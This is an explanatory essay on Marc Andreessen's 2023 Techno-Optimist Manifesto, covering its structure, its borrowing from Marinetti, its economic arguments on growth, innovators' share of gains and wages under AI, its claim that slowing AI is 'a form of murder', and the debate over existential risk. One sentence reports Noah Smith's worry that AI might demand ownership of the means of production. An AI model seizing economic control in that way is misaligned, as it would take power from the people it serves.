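# Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto: its text, claims and list of enemies

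## What the manifesto is and how it is written

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is an essay of about 5,200 words by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who posted it on his firm's website on 16 October 2023. He argues that technology driven by free markets is the source of nearly all human progress, that people should expand artificial intelligence and energy without limit, and that ideas such as "existential risk" and "sustainability" stand in the way. On 1 January 2026 the firm reposted, under the label "Perennial", the podcast episode *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), in which its two founders take listeners' questions about the manifesto.

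Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, at the University of Illinois in 1993. He then co-founded Netscape, which made the browser a commercial product. In 2009 he and Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, usually shortened to a16z, which has invested in many of the large internet companies and heavily in cryptocurrency.

Several earlier essays lead up to the manifesto. In "Why Software Is Eating the World", which the Wall Street Journal printed in August 2011, Andreessen predicted that software companies would take over large parts of the economy. He wrote "It's Time to Build" in April 2020, when the United States was short of coronavirus tests and ventilators, and blamed the shortages on a general unwillingness to build. In "Why AI Will Save the World", from June 2023, he defended AI against what he considered a moral panic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a rebuttal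 to this June essay, which some later accounts mistake for a reply to the manifesto. Yuval Levin (2024), in *For Whom Shall We Build?*, reads the manifesto as a more abstract companion to the 2020 essay. Andreessen invites the comparison by closing the manifesto with the words "It's time to build."

Andreessen explained why he wrote the manifesto in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, an interview with James Pethokoukis, a policy writer who had so far found nothing in it to disagree with. Andreessen describes a faith in progress that lasted from 1880 to 1940 and gave way after the 1960s. Since then, he thinks, journalists, officials, activists and some executives have run a "demoralization campaign" against people who try to build things, and the founders he works with feel it. He directs his criticism at this elite. He wrote for a 22-year-old finishing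 a degree and choosing between a government job, a large company and a startup in a rented garage. He said the manifesto would have been worth writing if it reached "another dozen Elon Musks".

Andreessen made a narrower complaint to Pethokoukis than in the manifesto, where he writes that "we" are all told to be "angry, bitter, and resentful about technology". Andreessen granted that most people like technology, citing opinion polls and the number of smartphones in use. He said the hostility was among those who set policy and run the media.

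### Fifteen parts and fifty-six saints

After three epigraphs, Andreessen divides the text into fifteen parts:

1. "Lies": critics wrongly blame technology for lost jobs, inequality, ruined nature and much else.
2. "Truth": technology built civilisation, and people should take pride in it again.
3. "Technology": everything good depends on growth, and technology is the only source of growth that lasts.
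4. "Markets": free markets organise technology best and spread its benefits.
5. "The Techno-Capital Machine": technology and markets feed each other in an endless upward spiral, for which he borrows a name from the philosopher Nick Land.
6. "Intelligence": AI is a "universal problem solver", and slowing it costs lives.
7. "Energy": everyone should have vastly more of it, from nuclear fission now and fusion later.
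8. "Abundance": cheap intelligence and cheap energy will push prices towards zero and let the population grow to 50 billion or more.
9. "Not Utopia, But Close Enough": techno-optimists accept people as they are.
10. "Becoming Technological Supermen": advancing technology is a virtue, and people should train themselves for it.
11. "Technological Values": the good techno-optimist prizes ambition, merit, courage, free inquiry, competition and a strong America.
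12. "The Meaning Of Life": abundance leaves room for religion, politics and individual choices about how to live.
13. "The Enemy": bad ideas and decayed institutions hold progress back.
14. "The Future": people have a duty to be optimistic, because the future is open.
15. "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism": the reader should go on to the works of 56 named people.

Most sentences are short, and many stand alone as paragraphs. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe". A reviewer in Fortune (2023) was vaguely reminded of Milton's blank verse. The style was deliberate. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that he had "amped up the feeling" to give young founders energy and a sense of moral purpose. The style makes the reasoning harder to follow, because premises, inferences and wishes all take the same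 form. The text does contain arguments, though. The part on growth rules out two of three possible sources of growth, and one passage on the gains from innovation ends with "QED".

Andreessen offers his list of patron saints "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations" and promises that whoever reads their work will become a techno-optimist too. He names sources for some claims, such as William Nordhaus for the estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, but he gives no work or page, so a reader who doubts a figure has to find the source.

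The list's 56 names are in alphabetical order by first name and do not share a single doctrine. They include Adam Smith, David Ricardo and the free-market economists Friedrich Hayek, Ludwig von Mises and Milton Friedman, but also Brad DeLong, an economist who served in the Clinton administration and with whom Andreessen says he does not always agree. One is a fictional character, John Galt, the inventor-hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. The list also includes Julian Simon, who held that people are "the ultimate resource", and Nick Land, who has written of advanced AI bringing about the disintegration of the human species.

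Two of the saints, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, were anonymous Twitter accounts when Andreessen listed them. They belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that favours unrestricted technological progress, above all in AI. The earliest known trace of e/acc is a May 2022 newsletter that the two wrote with two other pseudonymous authors. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has worked extensively on the danger that AI could cause human extinction. Adherents of e/acc generally consider that danger negligible and think competing AI systems on an open market would contain it better than regulators could. The word "accelerationism" comes from Land's accelerationism, the idea of intensifying capitalism and technology until they transform society. In December 2023 Forbes identified BasedBeffJezos as Guillaume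 Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

Andreessen put "e/acc" in his social media profile, but the manifesto never uses the term. It instead endorses "accelerationism", which it defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Andreessen also disagrees with Land on the main point, insisting that the techno-capital machine "works for us".

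### The line from Marinetti

In the part on technological supermen Andreessen paraphrases what he calls "a manifesto of a different time and place". He does not name it there, though its writer is among the saints. It is Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's *Manifesto of Futurism* (1909), the founding text of an Italian art movement that worshipped speed, machines and aggression. The passage begins "Beauty exists only in struggle" and goes on to claim that every masterpiece is aggressive, both of which come from Marinetti's seventh point. Then Andreessen changes one noun:

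The Techno-Optimist Manifesto adapts Marinetti's line "Poetry must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown," replacing "Poetry" with "Technology."

Critics focused on this because Marinetti later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto of 1919 and supported Mussolini. Current Affairs' *'Techno-Optimism' is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) says Andreessen approvingly quotes an "Italian fascist" and envisions a race of technologically augmented "supermen" and "conquerors". The manifesto uses both words but does not describe such a race. Under the heading about supermen, Andreessen recommends technical education, practical skills and working in teams.

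The paraphrase is weak evidence of fascist sympathies. Marinetti wrote the original ten years before the Fascist Manifesto, and Andreessen's version describes an assault on the unknown, not on other people. Andreessen leaves out the passages that point most directly to Marinetti's later politics, including one, quoted by Graham-Dixon in an essay on Futurism, in which Marinetti calls war "the only true hygiene of the world". Elsewhere in his manifesto, Andreessen counts statism and authoritarianism among his enemies and wants liberal democracies to be strong.

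The borrowing from Marinetti does show a taste for struggle as something good in itself. Andreessen also lists "aggression" among his values and describes techno-optimists as "not victims" but conquerors. Some of his allies disliked the borrowing too. Virginia Postrel, one of the manifesto's patron saints, considered objecting to Marinetti's inclusion when she shared the manifesto, since he wanted to destroy the museums that house the things she loves best. Neil Chilson, who defended the manifesto in City Journal, called the quotation an "unforced error". In *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism*, the same piece on the Center for Growth and Opportunity's site, he connects Marinetti with "high modernism", James C. Scott's term for an overconfident belief that science can master nature and human beings. Chilson notes that this belief fits poorly with the parts of the manifesto that draw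 on Thomas Sowell.

### "We are not Utopians"

In *A Conflict of Visions*, Sowell, an American economist, distinguishes two visions of society. In the constrained vision, people are flawed and will stay that way, and improvement comes through trade-offs and gradual change tested by experience. In the unconstrained vision, reason and good intentions can remake society. Andreessen identifies techno-optimism with the constrained vision, which he describes as taking people as they are, testing ideas against experience and leaving people free to choose.

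The day after publication, the Fortune columnist David Meyer (2023) doubted Andreessen's denial that his vision is utopian. In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer pointed out that Andreessen wants to push as many prices as possible to zero and the quality of life "into the stratosphere". Pethokoukis raised much the same objection with Andreessen directly, suggesting that his might be the unconstrained vision, with entrepreneurs in place of the planners.

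Andreessen answered with DeLong's phrase "slouching towards utopia", which he had already used in the manifesto. He said he has a better world in mind, not a perfect one. He argued that technologists are as flawed as everyone else, and that the things they build are flawed too. Goals may be large, he said, but change happens on the margin because some fallible person has to write the code.

Sowell's constrained vision fits the manifesto's account of how change comes about. The economy Andreessen describes runs on self-interest and on knowledge that no central authority has, and he doesn't expect anyone to become good. The vision fits his goals less well. He wants to drive intelligence and energy "both to infinity", and believes that technology can solve every material problem, including those it creates. Someone who held the constrained vision would ask what must be given up for each of these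 gains. Andreessen mostly denies that any sacrifice is needed, and sees no inherent conflict between growth and nature, or between profits and welfare. The clearest exception is in the part on the meaning of life, where he admits that machines take some choices away from people, but says that the freedom abundance brings more than makes up for it.

Andreessen was more cautious in conversation, telling Pethokoukis that "all new technologies bring risks" and that admitting this was part of not being utopian. The manifesto lists "risk management" among the names used for the demoralisation campaign. Levin, who admires much of the text, judges it "(mostly)" resistant to utopian temptations and finds a call for humility in it, but he makes an exception for the line that equates deaths from slower AI with murder. His judgement seems about right if "utopian" means planning a perfect society. But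 the manifesto is utopian if the word means expecting scarcity to all but disappear, and Andreessen partly concedes this in his heading "Not Utopia, But Close Enough".

### "A material philosophy, not a political philosophy"

Andreessen also claims that techno-optimism is not political, writing that some techno-optimists are left-wing and some are right-wing. Meyer called this as implausible as the first denial, since how a society progresses is a political matter. The political scientist Dave Karpf likewise treats techno-optimism as a political project, in which Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs and investors build a profitable future free of regulation.

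Andreessen told Pethokoukis that he had tried to make the text bipartisan and had heard from Democrats who liked it. He said much of it would have suited "the Clinton-Gore Democrats in the 1990s", when views that now sound radical were conventional. He has some grounds for this, since he writes that markets pay for welfare programmes and basic research, and he objects to neither. In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, Karpf, a critic of the manifesto, likewise compared reading it to finding that everyone had decided it was 1993 again.

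But the economic policy of a particular administration is still politics, so the reply supports only the weaker claim that the manifesto belonged to neither party. Andreessen rejects a universal basic income, wants many nuclear plants built and calls for American military strength, and governments decide all three. In the same interview, he more or less gave up the stronger claim that the manifesto wasn't political. He said he can predict nearly all of someone's other political views from their opinion of nuclear power, because behind the separate technologies lies "a deeper question of the ordering of society".

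### A creed, or a way of sorting people

Farrell thinks the text is less a political manifesto than an "apostolic credo for the Religion of Progress". He points out that Hayek, one of the manifesto's patron saints, wrote with scorn about an earlier "religion of the engineers", the followers of the French thinker Saint-Simon, who wanted an elite to rebuild society on scientific lines. Farrell concedes that they glorified the state, while Andreessen glorifies markets. That difference would have mattered a lot to Hayek. Farrell's parallel is stronger when he says that both creeds turn opponents into enemies of progress, when many of them simply have other interests or would be made worse off. The historian Adam Tooze, on the Foreign Policy podcast *Ones and Tooze*, also heard a Christian statement of faith in the repeated "we believe", and described the whole text as a faith-based view of history.

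Much of Andreessen's own language supports a religious reading of the manifesto. He names patron saints, says he brings "the good news", and refers to "fallen humanity". Even Max Olson, a sympathetic reader, asked when he shared the text from Andreessen's Substack whether the ideology was moving towards "religion status". The religious language is odd given Andreessen's moral defence of markets, which is that they occupy the sort of people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions".

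But none of it makes any claim in the manifesto false, and many of the sentences that begin "we believe" are ordinary economic propositions that readers can check. The economist Joshua Gans goes further and argues that technology improves partly because people who doubt it force its makers to confront its problems, so a society that adopted Andreessen's beliefs might well get less progress than he promises.

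Chilson thinks the manifesto should read like a creed, because a manifesto exists, he writes, "to sort the sheep from the goats" rather than to persuade. He divides the public into "Up Wing" optimists and "Down Wing" pessimists, terms from the 1970s futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, and takes the anger of journalists and academics as proof that the text is working. By that test, any hostile review counts in the manifesto's favour. The sorting also fails in practice, because several of the critics are optimists. Meyer wrote that he was all for techno-optimism. The AI researcher and entrepreneur Gary Marcus, quoted in Fortune (2023), said "I am a techno-optimist, too" but objected that optimism about the long run was no reason to ignore risks. Daniel Drezner, replying to Chilson, described himself as a fan of globalisation and innovation but stayed sceptical. The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed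 the manifesto in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, then wrote his own version to make clear what he meant by the term.

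## Growth, markets and wages: the economic argument

Many of the sentences that begin "we believe" belong to one chain of reasoning about growth. Andreessen sets it out early in the manifesto, and much of what he later writes about AI and energy depends on it. It runs like this:

1. Growth has only three sources: population growth, the use of natural resources, and technology.
2. Population can't supply growth for ever, because developed societies are losing people and the world total "may already be shrinking".
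3. Natural resources can't either, because their use has "sharp limits, both real and political".
4. So technology is the only perpetual source of growth.
5. "Everything good is downstream of growth."
6. So, in the long run, everything good depends on technology. (Andreessen leaves this step to the reader.)

Andreessen's list of three sources of growth is close to textbook economics. Economists commonly write output as a function of labour, capital, land and the level of technology, as Barnett (2025) does in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Andreessen leaves out capital, but this doesn't weaken his conclusion. Extra machines add less and less output when the workforce and technology stay the same, so a country can't keep growing just by saving.

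Showing that people and resources can't sustain growth forever doesn't prove that technology can. Barnett points out that productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation must therefore slow down at some point, but that limit is too distant to matter for decisions such as whether to build a reactor.

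A more immediate problem is that technology itself depends on population. In semi-endogenous growth models, new ideas come from researchers, and each advance makes the next one harder to find, so technology grows at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. If population can't keep growing, technology can't sustain that rate, at least while people do the research. Andreessen accepts part of this argument when he writes, following Simon, that more people bring more ideas.

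Andreessen could avoid this problem by letting machines do the research. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to do all economically valuable work. Technology then grows at the rate g/β, where g is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so growth no longer depends on population. The manifesto's growth argument therefore depends on AI more than Andreessen acknowledges, since without it his premise about shrinking populations counts against his conclusion.

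The claim that everything good is downstream of growth goes well beyond economics. Taken literally, it is false, because people had friendship and music during the many thousands of years when progress was "painfully slow", as one of the manifesto's epigraphs puts it. Smith adds that the Soviet Union invented much important technology and still impoverished its people. Just before making the claim, Andreessen quotes a milder one from the economist Paul Collier, that growth is "not a cure-all" but its absence is "a kill-all". Collier's version is much easier to defend, and it is enough to support most of Andreessen's argument.

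### Who keeps the gains

Andreessen argues that growth benefits everyone because innovators keep only 2% of the value they create. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The 2% figure comes from Nordhaus (2004), *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, a study of American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Schumpeterian profits are what innovators earn above the normal return on investment and risk.

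Nordhaus starts from a firm that cuts the cost of a product from C₀ to C₁. It sets the price at P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁), where α is the fraction of the saving that it keeps. Rivals imitate it and patents expire, so that fraction shrinks at a rate λ, to αe^(−λt) after t years. When productivity grows steadily at a rate h, innovation adds αh/(λ − h) to profit margins. Nordhaus estimated α by comparing margins with productivity growth in official statistics, and got between 5% and 10%, with a central value of 7%. He assumed that λ was 20% a year, which is consistent with data on patent renewals.

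If an innovation saves society $100 a year, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, about $2.60 a year after five years and less than $1 after ten, while the $100 saving continues. Nordhaus doesn't print his formula for adding up the years, but ordinary present-value arithmetic comes close to his result. At his discount rate of 10%, the savings are worth $100/0.10 = $1,000 today and the innovator's part is worth $7/(0.10 + 0.20) = $23.33, or 2.3%. If both also grow by 3% a year with the economy, the share is 1.8%. Nordhaus's own figure is 2.2%, and his various estimates run from 1.3% to 3.3%. At 2.2%, innovators keep about $2.20 of each $100 of surplus and everyone else gets $97.80, a ratio of about 44 to 1. Across his range of estimates, the ratio runs from about 29 to 1 to 76 to 1.

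Andreessen reports the figure fairly, apart from some rounding, but "inherently philanthropic" is harder to justify. Nordhaus counts only profit above the normal return, so an investor who earned an ordinary return for the risk would appear to have kept nothing. His productivity data include advances that nobody could own, such as better weather forecasts, so the whole 98% can't be credited to the market. The figure is also an average. Drug companies with strong patents may capture a large fraction of the gains, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the study. In farming, Nordhaus notes, productivity rose very fast without making farmers or tractor makers especially profitable.

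The surplus in this calculation consists of lower production costs. The calculation leaves out harm to people who neither make nor buy the product, and it doesn't show how the 98% is divided between rich and poor. In his newsletter The Future, Now and Then, Karpf gives an example of such harm from the month the manifesto was published. A driverless car run by Cruise collided with a pedestrian in California and drove on for 20 feet. The pedestrian wasn't a customer, so she could not have disciplined Cruise by taking her business elsewhere.

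Smith accepts that most of the benefit of a discovery goes to copycats, later inventors and the public, none of whom paid for it. Economists call this a positive externality. Unlike Andreessen, Smith concludes that markets will therefore supply too little research. Suppose a research project would cost $10 million and bring society $100 million, of which the inventor expects to collect $5 million. The project is well worth doing, but no profit-seeking firm will do it. The 2% figure is therefore also an argument for publicly funded research, and for patents and tax credits, which raise the inventor's share or lower the cost. Smith thinks existing measures are "still wildly insufficient". Andreessen treats basic research as something a rich society can afford, but Smith's argument implies that it also helps make a society rich.

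### Monopolies

Andreessen writes that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels", but later names monopolies and cartels among his enemies, though there would be few to oppose if markets prevented them. The most likely explanation is that he blames government for monopolies, since he lists them next to "regulatory capture", in which companies come to control the officials who are supposed to regulate them. On this reading, a properly free market would have no monopolies. But if any market with a monopoly counts as not properly free, the claim is true by definition and can't be used to predict how actual markets will behave.

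His argument about innovation also depends on some monopoly power, because inventors would earn nothing extra if rivals could copy them at once. Smith goes further and credits the transistor and generative AI to the laboratories of two monopolies, Bell and Google. He argues that their profits were large enough to pay for research that would mostly benefit others.

### Does comparative advantage guarantee jobs?

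The fear that machines will leave people without work often rests on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed number of jobs. Andreessen answers that human wants, and therefore demand, are infinite, so "job growth can continue forever". He is right that new wants create new work, but people won't necessarily do that work if machines can do it more cheaply. To argue that people will still have jobs, he turns to David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which he writes "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology" in a properly free market.

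Ricardo's principle is that two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose that a translator and an AI system can each produce technical drawings or translated pages:

| | Drawings per hour | Pages per hour | Cost of one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 10 | 0.1 drawing |
| AI | 20 | 50 | 0.4 drawing |

The AI is better at both translating and drawing, but the human gives up less drawing to translate a page. If they trade five pages for one drawing, each side gets twice as much for what it gives up. In an hour, the human can translate ten pages and exchange them for two drawings, instead of making just one. The AI's owner gets ten pages for two drawings, instead of giving up four to have the AI translate them.

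The price of AI time still limits what the human can earn. Ten pages take the AI twelve minutes, so nobody will pay her more for them than twelve minutes of AI time costs. If an hour of AI rents for $100, she can earn at most $20 an hour. If AI becomes so plentiful that an hour rents for $1, she can earn at most 20 cents. The figures in the table haven't changed and trade still benefits both sides. She can buy as many pages and drawings as before, because they have become cheaper too, but she also needs food and housing. Unless these become cheaper at the same pace, she is poorer, and Ricardo's principle doesn't guarantee that her wage will stay above any particular level. Barnett makes the same objection, writing that anyone willing to accept a low enough wage can find a job, so what matters is whether the wage will buy enough to eat.

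Smith defends a more careful version of Andreessen's claim in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on his blog Noahpinion in 2024 and reposted in 2026. He assumes that AI will be better than people at everything, but argues that people can still have well-paid work if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. Computing power might be such a limit. In his example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value as a doctor and $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the unit for medicine gives up $2,000 of engineering, so society does better to use it for engineering and leave medicine to the human.

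Smith calls this outcome possible, not guaranteed, and gives horses as a counterexample. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they took up urban land and human effort that became worth more elsewhere once motor vehicles arrived. AI and people both need energy and land, and the owners of AI might outbid everyone else for these resources. When he reposted the piece, Smith added that it supports some limit on data centres. Although he endorsed the manifesto, his view is far from Andreessen's guarantee for a properly free market, because he thinks people could lose out in an unrestricted one.

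Restrepo reaches a similar condition more formally. Once AI can do all the work that growth requires, a worker's wage can't exceed A × C, where C is the computing power needed to replace her and A is what a unit of computing power adds to output. He also shows that workers as a group can't end up with less than before if computing power and labour are the only scarce inputs. If they did, some of them could withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce as they used to. The proof fails if that zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy, although Restrepo expects AI to help increase the supply of both.

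### Wages and marginal productivity

Andreessen's second argument is that technology "drives wages up, not down", because markets set wages by the worker's marginal productivity and technology raises productivity. The first premise is standard economics. The second is true of average productivity, which is output per worker. But marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add, and it can move in the opposite direction from the average.

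Barnett uses a standard production function to show how AI could raise output while lowering wages. The function is Y = A·L^a·K^b, in which Y is output, A technology, L labour and K capital. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour, a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. AI that can replace any worker acts like an increase in L. If a is 0.6, b is 0.4 and AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten while capital and technology stay the same, total output and output per human worker almost quadruple, but the wage falls by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to where it was, and better technology can lift it higher. Barnett thinks this could keep wages rising for many years. He expects scarce land and energy to push wages down eventually, and guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years. He adds that people could still live well on dividends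 or welfare.

The amount of work that only people can do may matter more than any of this. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as many small tasks of differing complexity, with machines taking over ever more complex ones. The tasks complement each other, so cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. If enough hard tasks always remain for people, wages may rise forever, much as Andreessen expects. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse, and they may fall before then if automation outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation on the way to AGI could raise wages considerably but would reduce output.

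Andreessen cites "300 years of history" as evidence, and average wages did rise enormously over that time. But the period began when labour was becoming scarce. Korinek's lecture *The economics of transformative AI* describes how land was the bottleneck for most of history and people were expendable, until the Industrial Revolution made labour the bottleneck. AI could reverse this by making labour reproducible. The historical record is good evidence about machines that did some of people's work, but much weaker evidence about machines that could do all of it.

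RF Berlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* summarises work by Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle, who argue that technology can raise total income while lowering pay in the occupations most exposed to it. However, wages can rise even as workers' share of national income falls, a combination that Autor and Kausik (2026) examine in *Resolving the automation paradox*.

In September 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) described AI's effects on the labour market so far as "relatively muted", even though its use had grown rapidly. The paper, published by the AI company Anthropic's institute, compares three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate. In the most extreme, nearly one in five cognitive workers, such as managers and office staff, is unemployed, and wages in cognitive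 occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. Wages in all other occupations are 34% higher, partly because the model leaves out advances in robotics. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the muted effects seen by 2026 fit Andreessen's view and his critics' about equally well.

### The techno-capital machine

Andreessen combines these arguments in his account of the techno-capital machine. New technology lowers prices, which leaves buyers with money to spend on other things. Entrepreneurs invent goods to meet the new demand and employ more people and machines to make them. Competition selects the best ideas, which combine into better ones, and the cycle starts again at a higher level. Andreessen believes this cycle has run for hundreds of years and need never stop, and he advocates accelerationism to keep it going.

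Nick Land describes much the same feedback but doesn't think it serves human ends. In his 1990s essay "Meltdown", technology and capital fuse into a runaway process that takes over the planet, and nothing human survives. Andreessen takes the opposite view but gives no separate argument for it, so it has to rest on his claims about prices and wages. Consumers gain when prices fall, whoever designed the process. Whether people also keep earning enough to buy things depends on the conditions that Smith and Restrepo identify.

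In Restrepo's AGI economy, output keeps growing with computing power, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. If half of all workers stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed". This is a much less lurid future than Land's, and total wages may even be higher than they are now. People still own the computers, so the gains go to the owners and to anyone else who receives some of the income. Smith worries that AI might successfully demand ownership of the means of production, which would bring the economics closer to Land's picture. To share the gains, Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land. Andreessen thinks a basic income would turn people into "zoo animals", and public ownership of computing power would be hard to reconcile with his hostility to statism.

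## Artificial intelligence, energy and abundance

Andreessen calls intelligence and energy the "cornerstone resources" of the techno-capital machine. He describes them as "ideas, and the power to make them real", and expects that if both become cheap enough, almost everything else will too.

Andreessen places his hopes for intelligence in AI, which he calls a "universal problem solver". He believes just as firmly in "augmented intelligence", machines that make people more capable. He told Pethokoukis that joining people with machines would bring "a step-function upgrade in human intelligence", a sudden jump that would help both drug developers and artists. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he returns to the idea, presenting AI more as "cognitive augmentation" than as a replacement for people.

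The word "universal" is too strong, because finding a solution is often only part of the work. An AI system may design a drug or a cheap house, but someone still has to approve the drug and permit the house. Andreessen has since made a similar point in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), which warns that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, not technological.

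### "A form of murder"

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that when someone prevents an AI that would have prevented deaths, those deaths are "a form of murder". The argument has three premises:

1. AI will save lives, for instance by curing diseases and preventing car crashes.
2. Slowing AI down delays this, so people die who would have lived.
3. Failing to prevent a death that one could have prevented is morally like killing.
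4. So slowing AI down is morally like killing.

Pethokoukis called the line "an obvious truth" and asked Andreessen to defend it. Andreessen cited Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist and one of his patron saints, who warned that people judge policies by the effects they see and forget the effects they don't. Andreessen said that millions of people die every year from the smoke of wood and other fuels burned in their homes because they lack modern energy. Hardly anyone in a rich country sees these deaths. He argued that deaths from delayed medical advances are likewise "every bit as severe and important" as shootings.

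Bastiat makes a good point about counting. A death from an untreated disease is as great a loss as a death from a bullet, and a government that ignores it is making a mistake. In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, agrees that delaying technology in general by even a decade has "incredibly high" costs. He points to a chart of life expectancy on which both world wars are brief dips in a century of enormous gains.

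There is now good evidence that AI can save lives. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Finding more cancers should save lives, but these results don't show how many.

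Waymo's driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). The effect on deaths is harder to measure. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance.

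Whether slowing AI would delay such benefits depends on what a government slows. Meyer asked who wants to slow AI in science and medicine. A limit on the most powerful general-purpose models need not delay a system that reads mammograms, although it would slow some research, since scientists use general models too. The manifesto's "any deceleration" would also include waiting for the results of a trial like the Swedish one, and without trials nobody would know which medical systems save lives. By April 2026 Andreessen was also less confident that change would come quickly. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he says that the "messy reality of 8 billion people" will make change slower than either utopians or doomers expect. If hospitals take years to adopt a new system, getting it a few months later causes fewer deaths than the manifesto implies.

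Bastiat's rule also requires counting the deaths that AI might cause. Suppose that AI would save a million lives a year, that delaying it by a year would lose all of those lives, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Suppose too that developers could use the extra year to make a catastrophe less likely. These numbers are purely illustrative:

| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved by the reduction | Lives lost to the delay | Net result of the delay |
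|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 million | 1 million more deaths |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 1 million | 920,000 more deaths |
| 1 in 8,000 | 1 million | 1 million | No difference |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1 million | 7 million fewer deaths |

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% should therefore favour the delay if it would remove a tenth of that risk. If AI would save 30 million lives a year, about half of all deaths worldwide, the delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.37 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. If the extra year did nothing for safety, or let a more reckless developer take the lead, Andreessen would be right that the delay leads to more deaths. The manifesto does not estimate any of these quantities.

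Even if a delay led to more deaths overall, "murder" would be the wrong word. Murder is intentional killing, and legislators who vote for safety tests don't intend anyone's death. Most people think killing is worse than failing to save, though some philosophers disagree. James Rachels argued that a man who watches his young cousin drown to gain an inheritance is as bad as one who drowns him. But if every failure to save someone is like killing, the charge of murder also applies to anyone who could pay for cleaner stoves and doesn't, including investors who put their money into cryptocurrency.

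Andreessen could reply that regulators actively stop others from helping, like someone who holds back a lifeguard. Holding back a rescuer is usually very wrong, but it can be right if the rescue would endanger other people. In an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver hurrying to save five people may not run over someone trapped on the road. If a new AI system might kill people who never agreed to the risk, its developers are more like the driver than the lifeguard, even if they intend no harm. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, and the unexpected fallout caused many deaths.

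### The case against existential risk

Andreessen lists "existential risk" first among the names of the demoralisation campaign, but the manifesto doesn't argue that the risk is small. He had made that argument four months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), which calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. He writes that AI doesn't want anything and won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". In his view, evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control.

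He also calls the fear unscientific, asking what hypothesis anyone could test and what would refute it. He questions the motives of those who warn of the danger, comparing them to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of the Prohibition era. The Baptists sincerely thought alcohol was evil, and the bootleggers profited when the law banned it. He thinks the bootleggers in AI are company bosses who want regulation to shut out competitors. He admits that questioning people's motives doesn't answer their arguments.

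Dwarkesh Patel replied that good intentions don't keep a technology under control, since the engineers who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down. Andreessen himself expects AI to help cure all diseases and reach the stars. It might also become more powerful than any human, so he can't simply assume that people will control it. In response to Andreessen's warning about China getting ahead, Patel thought much of the harm would come from China's neglect of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. China's government might care a great deal about having obedient AI. But any poor alignment that is dangerous in China would also be dangerous in California.

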